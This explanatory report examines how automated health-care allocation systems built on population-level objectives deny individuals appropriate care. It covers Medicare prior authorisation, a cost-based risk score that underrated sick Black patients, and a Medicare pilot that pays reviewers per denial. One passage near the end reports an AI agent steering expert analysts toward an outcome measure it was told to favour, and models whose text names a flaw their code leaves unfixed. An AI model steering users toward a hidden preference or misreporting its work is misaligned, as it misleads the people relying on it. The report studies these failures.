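# Individual harm from population-level objectives in automated allocation systems

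## How automated systems decide who gets care

An allocation system is the arrangement an insurer, hospital or public agency uses to distribute a limited good, such as rehabilitation, home care, surgery or donor organs. It includes a statistical model or formula, a rule that turns the output into a decision, people who review that decision, and a way to appeal it. Many of these systems have a population-level objective, a goal defined as a sum or average over many people, such as total spending, average waiting time or total years of life. Such a system can deny a person appropriate care even when every part works correctly.

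Joan Pruitt, a hypothetical 79-year-old patient, breaks her hip. After four days in hospital, she moves to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily physiotherapy and medical nursing. Her insurer approves the move, but on day 15 she receives a notice that coverage will end on day 17. Her physiotherapist thinks she needs to stay until about day 26, because an old stroke weakened her left leg and she cannot yet climb the four steps to her front door. No one at the insurer has made a mistake or wishes her harm.

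### Medicare, fixed payments and prior authorisation

Pruitt has Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Members can get their benefits directly from the federal government ("traditional Medicare") or from a private plan under contract to it ("Medicare Advantage"). Pruitt is in a Medicare Advantage plan. These plans cover 35 million people in 2026, 55% of those eligible, according to *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, an enrolment study from the health policy organisation KFF (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026).

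The government pays Pruitt's insurer a fixed amount per member per month. The amount varies with the county, the health of the plan's members, the plan's quality rating and its estimated costs, but it does not rise if Pruitt stays nine days longer. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG, 2022), describes the resulting incentive to deny services as a central concern about this way of paying. The savings also benefit other members. Freed and colleagues explain in a companion brief on premiums and benefits that cost controls help plans finance extras such as dental and hearing care.

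Medicare Advantage insurers control costs mainly through prior authorisation, in which they decide before treatment whether to pay for it. Nearly all members (99%) are in plans that require it for some services, and 95% are in plans that require it for skilled nursing stays. Insurers refused 7.7% of the nearly 53 million requests they decided in 2024, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). A partial refusal might mean ten therapy sessions when the clinician asked for fourteen. Insurers scrutinise nursing stays because they are expensive. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

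The official test for payment is medical necessity. According to the government booklet *Medicare Coverage of Skilled Nursing Facility Care* (2025), a doctor must have ordered skilled care that the patient needs daily and can, as a practical matter, get only as an inpatient. The services must also be "reasonable and necessary" for her condition. Care can qualify if it improves a patient's condition, maintains it or slows its decline, so a plateau in Pruitt's progress would not by itself end her coverage. A patient who needs only help with washing and dressing does not qualify. The often-quoted 100 days of coverage are a maximum, and few patients could claim them all.

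A federal rule that took effect in 2023 limits insurers further. According to KFF's summary, they may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or check medical necessity, and they may not apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does. The written rules therefore don't allow the insurer to send Pruitt home to save money.

### From objective to appeal

Suppose the insurer's managers set the objective of keeping total spending on post-hospital care within a budget without increasing readmissions. In that objective, Pruitt is one term in a very large sum.

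The developers then need a target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. They would like it to be the number of days of rehabilitation a patient needs. No database holds that number, so they take one that billing records do hold, the number of days that past patients stayed. From Pruitt's age, diagnosis, home situation and mobility at admission, the model calculates the average stay of past patients like her. In symbols, the prediction is $\hat{y} = E[Y \mid X = x]$, where $Y$ is the length of stay and $x$ the facts on file. For her it comes to 17 days. (The tool nH Predict supplies US insurers with real estimates of this sort.)

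The refusal comes from the decision rule rather than the prediction. In this example, the rule is to end coverage on the predicted day unless a reviewer extends it. If the rule were instead to phone the facility on day 17 and ask how the patient is doing, the same estimate would be harmless and possibly useful.

A human reviewer then sees the number and the facility's notes and may grant more days. The reviewer may work for a contractor rather than the insurer. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities among 19 insurers in June 2024.

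Pruitt can appeal. When an insurer ends a stay it had approved, a timely appeal goes to an independent reviewer instead of the insurer, according to *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Medicare's *Fast appeals* gives the deadlines. The notice must reach her at least two days before coverage ends, and she must file by noon on the day before it ends, so a notice on day 15 gives her until noon on day 16. The reviewer asks why she thinks care should continue, reads her medical records, and decides by close of business on the day after the information arrives. If she loses, she may have to pay for any days after the end date. If she misses the deadline, she can still ask the insurer to reconsider, but it will pay for further days only if she wins.

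In this example, the appeal is the only stage where the budget plays no part in the decision. The independent reviewer looks at one patient's records and one set of coverage rules. Most cases never reach an appeal. KFF found that patients and clinicians appealed 11.5% of denied prior authorisation requests in 2024.

### Why there has to be a rule, and which rules designers choose

Even without automated systems, if ten people need a liver and only one is available, the recipient has to be chosen by a person, a queue or a lottery. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political theorist Jon Elster to set out three principles that institutions use when they allocate by individual welfare. They can serve the person who is worst off now, the person who will be best off afterwards, or the person who will gain most. These principles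 can select different people. For example, if there is one rehabilitation place and treatment would raise patient A from 20 to 30 on a mobility scale of 0 to 100, B from 70 to 90, and C from 35 to 70, the first principle selects A, the second B and the third C. Treating C gives the highest total score in this example, but Das does not think that any of the three principles is best in all settings.

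The money available for care is less fixed than the supply of donor livers. Freed and colleagues cite figures showing that Medicare pays private plans 14% more per person than it would spend on similar people in traditional Medicare, an extra $76 billion in 2026. How much is available for nursing stays is therefore partly a political and commercial decision. The money is still finite, and checking requests can cut spending that improves nobody's health. Medicare tested whether prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips could reduce spending while maintaining access and quality. KFF reports that the scheme met its requirements, saved about $650 million over four years and went nationwide.

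*Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviews work from 2020 to 2023 on algorithms that allocate scarce resources to individuals. The reviewers screened 1,070 papers and kept 75, of which 71% concerned healthcare. At least 60% took what the reviewers call an aggregate approach, in which the designer sets one objective for the whole population and a solver finds the allocation that scores best. The objectives included average waiting time, overall outcome, cost, use of capacity and doctors' satisfaction. Most of the other papers ranked people one by one, for instance by predicted survival after a transplant. Although this approach assesses each person separately, it still uses data about others to determine their position in the ranking.

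The reviewers also sorted papers by whether the aim concerned people or resources. For example, a hospital can minimise waiting with the beds it has, or minimise the number of beds it needs to keep waits tolerable. In 76% of the papers, the aim concerned people.

Papers that gave figures reported large gains over existing practice, with waiting times improving by 49% on average and survival by 20%. These gains are a serious argument for optimisation, but they come from the designers' own comparisons, usually on the quantity they had optimised. An average wait can also fall by half while some patients wait longer, and none of the measures that Esnaashari and colleagues recorded would show this. Only 32% of the papers gave any ethical reasoning for their choice of goal, and three of the 75 checked for bias.

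### Whose intent

Individual intent is what the patient, the treating clinician and the people who wrote the coverage rules want the system to do in a particular case, rather than across a population. All three agree that Pruitt should stay until she can manage her steps, but in other cases they will often disagree. A patient may want to stay because she is lonely at home, while her doctor sees no further need for daily therapy. In that case, the doctor's view matches the coverage rules.

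Other parties have different aims. The contractor that operates the system wants to make fast, consistent decisions and have its contract renewed. The insurer wants to stay within its fixed payments and offer benefits that attract members. Congress wanted older people to get necessary care and private plans to manage costs. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the economists' term "principals" for everyone on whose behalf a system might act, and argues that nobody can call a system aligned without specifying for whom.

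Observers can choose among many intentions when they judge an outcome. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that unless they fix the intention before they see the outcome, they can describe almost any bad result as unintended. Neither a fall on her steps on day 18 nor a safe return home would prove whether the insurer owed Pruitt more days. The coverage rules are the best available standard because officials wrote them before she broke her hip. A wrongful denial is therefore a refusal of care that the applicable coverage rules entitle the person to receive.

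### Three gaps

A system that functions correctly can still fail Pruitt in three ways. The names that follow are coined here and are not standard terms.

The proxy gap is the difference between what a system measures and what its designers wanted it to measure. Here, they wanted the number of days of care patients needed but used the number of days patients received. Some past patients left early because their coverage or savings ran out, and the billing records don't distinguish their short stays from those of patients who recovered quickly. A better-known example is a risk score that predicted patients' health care spending instead of how ill they were.

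The prediction gap is the difference between the estimate for a group and the actual outcome for one of its members. Suppose the developers fix the target variable, and 17 days is exactly the average need of patients with Pruitt's profile. The model is then calibrated, meaning that among people with the same predicted value, the average outcome equals that value. But half of these patients might need 8 days and half 26, so the average would be correct for the group but wrong for every patient in it. Pruitt's weak leg puts her among those who need 26, and the model has no input for it. The developers could add one, but other patients would differ in some other way that the file omits. Das notes that outcomes in many of these fields are hard to predict at all.

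These two gaps can reinforce each other. If coverage stops on day 17, the patients who need 8 days leave on day 8 and the others leave on day 17, so the new records show an average stay of 12.5 days. If the developers retrain the model on those records and the insurer applies the same rule, coverage stops at 12.5 days, the next average is 10.25, and the average keeps falling towards 8 even if nobody makes a mistake. This assumes that no reviewer grants an extension, nobody wins an appeal and nobody pays privately, so a real decline would be slower.

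The aggregation gap is the difference between what is best for the total and what one person is owed. To isolate it, give the insurer perfect knowledge and a kinder objective, the greatest total mobility that its budget can buy. Pruitt's nine extra days cost $5,400 and would raise her mobility score by 20 points. The same money would buy home physiotherapy for six other members, who would gain 5 points each, or 30 together. Formally, the insurer chooses which requests to fund so as to

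$$\text{maximise } \sum_i b_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B,$$

where $b_i$ is the benefit of request $i$, $c_i$ its cost, $B$ the budget, and $x_i$ is 1 if the insurer funds the request and 0 if not. When each request is small beside the budget, the solution is very nearly a cutoff: fund whatever yields enough benefit per dollar. Pruitt's request yields 3.7 points per thousand dollars and the others yield 5.6. If the cutoff lies at 5, she goes home. The cutoff depends on the budget and on everyone else's requests, so in a quieter year the same woman with the same hip would have stayed. Nowhere in the formula is there a term for whether the coverage rules entitle her to the days.

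### "Working as designed"

A system is working as designed when its outputs follow from the specified objective and rule, with no coding or data error. A denial of care results from the design, rather than another kind of failure, if the system would still issue it after every bug was fixed, every record completed, and every dishonest act undone.

If a programmer had confused the code for a hip fracture with the code for a planned hip replacement, a clerk had left Pruitt's stroke out of the field meant for it, or a reviewer had signed for notes he never opened, correcting the error would give her a new estimate and perhaps her nine days. But if the model has no field for old strokes, there is nothing to correct and the denial stands.

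Discrimination against a group is a separate matter, though a system that works as designed can still discriminate because of the target its designers chose. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, describes "allocative harms" as problems that arise when algorithmic decisions fall unevenly on different groups. Because that definition compares groups, it would not cover a system that refused men and women, and Black and white patients, at identical rates, even though Pruitt could still lose her nine days under it.

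One weakness of the test is that it needs a specification to test against. If the design document calls for a prediction of days needed and the code predicts days paid for, one engineer will call that a bug and another a reasonable proxy. Judging the system by its written objective and rule, rather than by what the designers hoped for, settles most such cases but probably not all. Passing the test also does not excuse anyone, because people chose the objective, and a denial that follows from it may still break the law, for instance if the insurer must consider individual circumstances.

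### What better specification can repair

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, call the proxy gap a misspecified objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines an AI as misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. LaCroix traces one kind of misalignment to proxy metrics that fail to capture the intended goal. Großmann expects trouble from strong optimisation in particular, citing a formal result by Skalse and colleagues that pursuing a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. In principle at least, a better measure would shrink the gap.

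Better measurement does not shrink the aggregation gap. In the mobility example, the insurer measured the right thing for everyone without error, and Pruitt still lost her days. LaCroix allows for this case, in which a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently but remain misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others.

One could argue that the insurer misspecified the objective by leaving out Pruitt's entitlement, but that depends on what its managers intended. If they meant to honour every entitlement and forgot to write that down, they made an ordinary specification error. They can fix it by adding a constraint that the system must fund every request that meets the coverage rules, then maximise the total with what remains. If they intended to maximise the total alone, the specification is accurate, and they disagree with Pruitt about what she is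 owed. In this case, the constraint would also deprive other members of ten points of mobility, but federal rules already require the insurer to accept that loss for nursing care. The same constraint would be impossible for donor livers, because there are too few to honour every claim.

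## Predicting spending in place of need

The best-documented proxy gap in health care comes from a commercial risk score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the score's inputs and outputs, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial product. The score's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, but it ranked them by the predicted cost of their care.

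### How the score chose patients

The extra help was a care-management programme, in which dedicated nurses coordinate treatment for people with complex illnesses and clinics reserve additional primary care appointments for them. These programmes are expensive, so health systems offer them to few patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

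Ideally, a health system would enrol the patients who would gain most from the programme, but it is difficult to estimate how each patient would fare with and without it. Developers usually assume instead that the people with the greatest needs will gain most, and try to predict need. Here, the manufacturer used total medical spending as the target variable. The model took one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, and predicted the next year's spending. The manufacturer deliberately left race out of the inputs.

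Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance, mostly commercial. The health system automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, the system gave the patient's primary care doctor a summary of the patient's records and asked whether the programme would help.

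### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using data from earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

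The score was, however, a nearly unbiased predictor of spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the calibration of the spending predictions separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers ran a simulation to express the gap in terms of programme places. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the next pair were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

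The 46.5% figure is widely quoted, but I would not read it as a forecast of what a better score would achieve.

The simulation relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance. It also moved only Black patients into the programme, so equally sick White patients below the threshold remained outside it.

### Why an accurate prediction gave this result

Spending depends on how ill people are and on how much care they get for their illnesses. A simple model is $C = aN$, where $C$ is a patient's spending, $N$ is the number of chronic conditions, and $a$ is the amount spent on each. Suppose $a$ is \$5,000 for patients who can easily see a doctor and \$4,000 for those who can't. Predicted spending of \$20,000 then corresponds to four conditions in the first group and five in the second. The prediction is correct for both groups, but anyone who treats it as a measure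 of illness will underestimate how ill the second group is.

The hospital's records fit this pattern. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than White patients. They generated less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. In symbols, with $R$ for the score and $H$ for illness, the researchers found that

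$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}] \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}].$$

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work even when they have insurance. Black patients also trust the health system less on average, and some doctors treat them differently. In one randomised trial the researchers cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

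A more accurate cost model would not help, and might make things worse. Medicare adjusts its payments to private plans using a formula that predicts each member's cost from age, sex and diagnoses. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg et al., 2026) presents a replacement called Franklin, which explains 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15% for the current formula. Franklin placed 15.8% of Black members and 22.9% of Hispanic members in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, while the current formula placed 10.1% and 12.2% there. Franklin's figures were closer to actual spending, which put 16.0% and 23.1% of these groups in the lowest tenth. Medicare's formula sets payments to plans and does not choose patients for care. But if a health system ranked patients by predicted cost, the more accurate model would place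 more Black and Hispanic patients at the bottom of the list.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested how much the choice of target mattered. They trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of their data, again leaving out race. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They scored the remaining third with each model and examined the patients at or above the 97th percentile.

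| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the selected group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for a smaller share of total spending, a larger share of illness, and almost the same share of avoidable costs. A health system that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have given up very little by switching.

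The researchers also contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two groups then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced its target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

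Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared the same three targets with a different method. They used a small neural network to estimate how much data a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. A large difference between groups suggests that a label such as "high risk" describes different kinds of patients in each group. Among high-risk patients, they found a significant difference between Black and White patients for both cost targets, but no significant difference for chronic conditions.

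Changing the target reduced the gap a great deal in this case, but chronic conditions are still a proxy for need. They enter the records only when a doctor diagnoses them, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthy as well as inexpensive to treat.

### Anyone who needs care and has spent little

The same error can affect a patient of any race. Suppose Joan Pruitt's insurer had scored its members in the year before her fall. She has six chronic conditions, but she no longer drives and the nearest specialist is 40 miles away, so she misses most appointments and costs the insurer \$4,000 a year. Another member has two conditions, sees three specialists, takes an expensive arthritis drug and costs \$30,000 a year. If both members' costs stay the same, a perfectly accurate cost model will rank the other member far above Pruitt. Without a nurse to arrange transport, Pruitt will keep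 missing appointments, and her score will be low again the next year.

The hospital data show that patients in the same band of cost scores can differ greatly in how ill they are. The researchers simulated two ways to fill the programme, with the number of patients taken from each band the same in both. When they picked patients at random within each band, those selected accounted for 3.4% of all active chronic conditions. When they picked the patients with the worst predicted health, those selected accounted for 6.4%. Both groups accounted for 4.4% of total costs. The Black share rose from 18.3% to 26.9%, but this can explain only a small part of the difference in illness, because at the enrolment threshold Black patients had only about a quarter more conditions than White patients. Most of the difference must be between individuals of the same race.

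Doctors reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile, so they could have noticed such patients. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 18.3% expected from random selection within each band.

The review *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) observes that medical spending reflects people's income and insurance as well as their illness. A developer could equalise results between Black and White patients by adding points to every Black patient's score, but this would not help a White patient whose spending is low because they cannot reach a clinic. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) notes more generally that an algorithm can satisfy fairness criteria for groups while predicting the wrong quantity. She proposes testing whether a model predicts its intended outcome better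 than it predicts an outcome it should not be predicting.

### Incomplete objectives and Goodhart's law

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically what can happen when a machine optimises an objective that leaves out part of what matters. A person cares about $L$ features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The person's true utility $U$ rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so the state of the world $s$ must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every feature. The machine keeps improving its own objective as far as this constraint allows.

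They first prove that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could shift resources from an omitted feature to one in its objective and score higher.

This outcome is not always bad for the person, and the paper's main theorem identifies when it is. The key condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition. When it holds, and an omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually drives the person's utility to or below any chosen level. The paper also proves the converse, that without the condition this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

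The paper's example concerns content recommendation and has four features. A simpler version for health care has two, savings $m$ and patients' health $h$. Suppose true utility is $m + h$, resources require $m^2 + h^2 \le 100$, and neither feature can fall below zero. The machine's objective includes only savings.

| Stage | Savings | Health | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
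| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Later | 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first, the machine improves the overall result, because giving up a little health produces large savings. After the best point, each further unit of savings requires giving up more than one unit of health, and the final state is worse than the starting one. The loss stops there only because health cannot fall below zero in this example.

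Several of the theorem's assumptions fit health care badly. A care-management score ranks people for a limited number of places, and doctors and regulators can intervene long before anyone trades all of the patients' health for savings. The cost score also reflected need, though in distorted form, because sicker people usually cost more. The theorem concerns one person with one set of values, whereas patients, insurers and governments want different things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining many people's preferences to future work. The theorem is a good reason to distrust strong optimisation of a fixed, incomplete objective, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how much harm a particular score will do.

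The authors also analyse two remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing the features its objective omits. An insurer could try this by protecting certain kinds of care from savings measures, but it would first have to know which kinds to protect. The other is to let people revise the objective regularly. In the example, a manager who checked at the best point could stop the machine or add health to its objective. The manufacturer made this kind of revision when it changed the target, but only after outsiders had compared the scores with medical records.

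Goodhart's law is the related observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes research on the law as the study of how optimising a proxy can diverge from the intended goal. The hospital's cost score fits the law only partly, because spending was already a distorted measure of illness before anyone ranked patients by it.

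Medicare's payment formula is a clearer case. Diagnoses raise the payments, so plans have a reason to record more of them, and each extra diagnosis makes the formula's score a worse guide to who is ill. Shenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that recording extra diagnoses costs Medicare \$49 billion a year. *New healthcare payment models* (Crowley, Harner and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation into nurse home visits that increasingly serve to generate diagnoses instead of coordinating care.

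### If the purpose is to save money

An insurer might argue that cost is the right target because the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable on this view, because the programme aimed partly to reduce costs and patients with the highest future costs could plausibly benefit most. The choice was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

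A nurse cannot prevent all high spending. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will cost a great deal whatever a care manager does. Someone who has just started insulin may cost much less, but timely help could prevent a crisis. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review suggests that care management programmes mainly prevent emergencies and increase spending on primary care and help at home, without reducing spending overall. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better target than total cost, even for an insurer that cares only about money.

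Sheth and colleagues tested a more direct approach with 9,266 people in Washington State on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One group of clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. Another group switched to ranking them by how much the programme would reduce that risk. The two methods agreed on only 20.4% of the patients in the top third. After the switch, patients in the second group had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected. Their medical spending was \$123 per member per month lower than the \$226 expected.

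These results support the case against ranking by risk, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Care teams reached only about three in ten patients, yet visits fell by half overall. If the entire reduction came from the patients they reached, those patients' visits would have had to fall by about 300 per 1,000 member-months, but the study's estimate for them is 208. The health system and its contractor, Waymark, chose which clinics would switch instead of randomising them. All but one of the authors work for Waymark, which earns its money from reductions in hospital use. Patients in the comparison group were ranked by predicted hospital use, not cost, so the study tests the objection only indirectly.

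The insurer's reply succeeds in one respect, because there is no longer a proxy gap if its managers want only to save money and choose a target that predicts savings well. Pruitt may still not get a nurse, because helping her see a specialist would increase spending. Ranking patients by benefit might not help her either. Both groups of clinics in Washington considered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted hospital use, and that group may not include a person who stays at home with untreated illness. Her exclusion would then follow from the programme's purpose, which makes it an aggregation gap.

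### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Cost remains a common target. Sheth and colleagues report that Medicaid programmes typically offer care management to 3–5% of members, and usually choose them by predicted cost or hospital use. HFMA's *Finding the right 5%*, a recent article from a trade body for health care finance, recommends projected cost as one of the most practical indicators of who needs coordinated care. It also advises using laboratory results and medication records, and leaving room for clinical judgement. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) reports on AI models that found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for older methods. These figures do not show whether the models also found the sickest patients.

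Cost prediction has also been proposed for publicly funded health systems. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) presents Norwegian models that predict which adults will have very high costs, and proposes using them to target prevention. Past costs and existing illness were the main predictors. Adding people's answers to health surveys improved accuracy, and models that used only the surveys performed acceptably. Surveys could in principle reveal illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but a model that uses them to predict cost will still rank those people low if they go on to spend little.

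Some health care providers also treat payment scores as a guide to who needs care, according to Crowley and colleagues. To test this use, they used the patient categories in Medicare's payment formula to predict hospital stays for 553,065 older people. The fifth of patients with the highest predicted use had 69 stays per 100 people in a year, compared with 27 per 100 overall. But 63% of that top fifth had no stay, and about half of all stays occurred among the other four-fifths. The predictions were accurate on average for each fifth but did little to identify which individuals would need help.

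Other researchers are building scores from illness instead. Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026), in *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, propose a weighted count of 38 chronic conditions, which they tested on 27,190 members of a health plan over six years. The score's purpose is still partly financial, because they want to identify patients at risk of repeated hospital stays and the high costs that follow.

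Analysts now also use language models to help build predictive tools, which can leave the choice of target partly to the AI. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly instructed their AI agent to favour. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment, and checked whether the code mistakenly trained on everyone's outcomes, including those of people who had received extra help. Patients who received intensive care, for example, may look low-risk in the records because the care worked, so a tool trained this way will underestimate the risk of leaving similar patients without it. Under the paper's assumptions, a programmer can correct this by training only on people who did not receive the extra care.

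Without guidance, none of the six models tested in August 2026 made the correction in the health care task. Five newer models tested in September made it in 2% of their answers. In another 40% of their answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of answers across the study were correct. Zhang and Coston leave poor proxies such as spending to later research, partly because such proxies have no comparably simple fix.

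## Paying reviewers by the spending they avert

A hospital that ranks patients by cost uses spending as a stand-in for need. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), the government also uses spending to set the pay of reviewers, who each receive a share of the money their denials save. The reviewers are private technology companies, which have used AI since January 1, 2026, to help decide whether certain treatments in six states meet Medicare's coverage rules.

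WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed permission in advance. Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* reports that in 2023 prior authorisation applied to less than 1% of spending under Part B, which pays for doctors' services and outpatient care. The pilot runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company for each state.

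### Which treatments need approval, and how

CMS chose services that it considers vulnerable to fraud, waste and abuse. The most common is a steroid injection into the spine for back pain. Others include implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes used to cover chronic wounds. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Published totals range from 13 to 41 services, probably because some counts group related procedures.

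Joan Pruitt has a private plan, so WISeR doesn't affect her. But suppose her brother Ray lives in Ohio and has traditional Medicare. One of his vertebrae has collapsed, and his surgeon wants to stabilise it with bone cement, a procedure that WISeR applies to.

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the surgeon can either operate first and then bill Medicare, or request approval before operating. If he operates first, the contractor that processes Medicare claims will hold the bill while the WISeR company asks for Ray's records, which the surgeon has 45 days to supply. If he requests approval, the company should normally answer within three days. The limit is two days if waiting could endanger Ray's life, health or ability to recover function.

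The company first checks that the request is complete and falls within the pilot. Its software and clinicians then compare Ray's documents with Medicare's coverage criteria, which WISeR does not change. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, calls the process "AI-assisted" because human clinicians also take part. An approval lasts 120 days.

Before denying a request on medical grounds, the company must have a clinician review it and confirm that it fails the criteria. The clinician's signature does not show whether anyone considered Ray individually. The company can also deny a request because of technical errors or missing documents. Its letter must explain the decision in detail. The surgeon can correct and resubmit the request as many times as he likes, and when he does, he can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

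Formal appeals are harder to reach because they begin only after Medicare has refused a bill. If the company denies Ray's request and the surgeon operates anyway, Medicare will automatically refuse to pay, and the surgeon or Ray can then appeal. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the operation before an appeal can start. If the surgeon won't take that risk, Ray depends on him to keep resubmitting the request.

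From July 2026, a company must exempt doctors from the process if they submitted at least ten requests in an assessment period and had at least 90% approved. The company may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company can check up to ten of the doctor's claims.

### The payment formula

A company earns money only from denials. For each denial that stands, the payment is

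$$V = B \times (1 - d) \times 0.25 \times q.$$

The regional benchmark $B$ is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the state for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount $d$ is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in that state refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because those savings would have occurred without WISeR. The quality multiplier $q$ is 1.00 for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 for one that earns 60–84%, and 0.90 for one that earns less.

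Suppose the benchmark for Ray's procedure is \$10,000 and the discount is 10%. If the company denies his request and the denial stands, it earns \$10,000 × 0.9 × 0.25, or \$2,250. With the lowest quality score, it earns \$2,025. If it approves the request, it earns nothing and still has to pay for the review.

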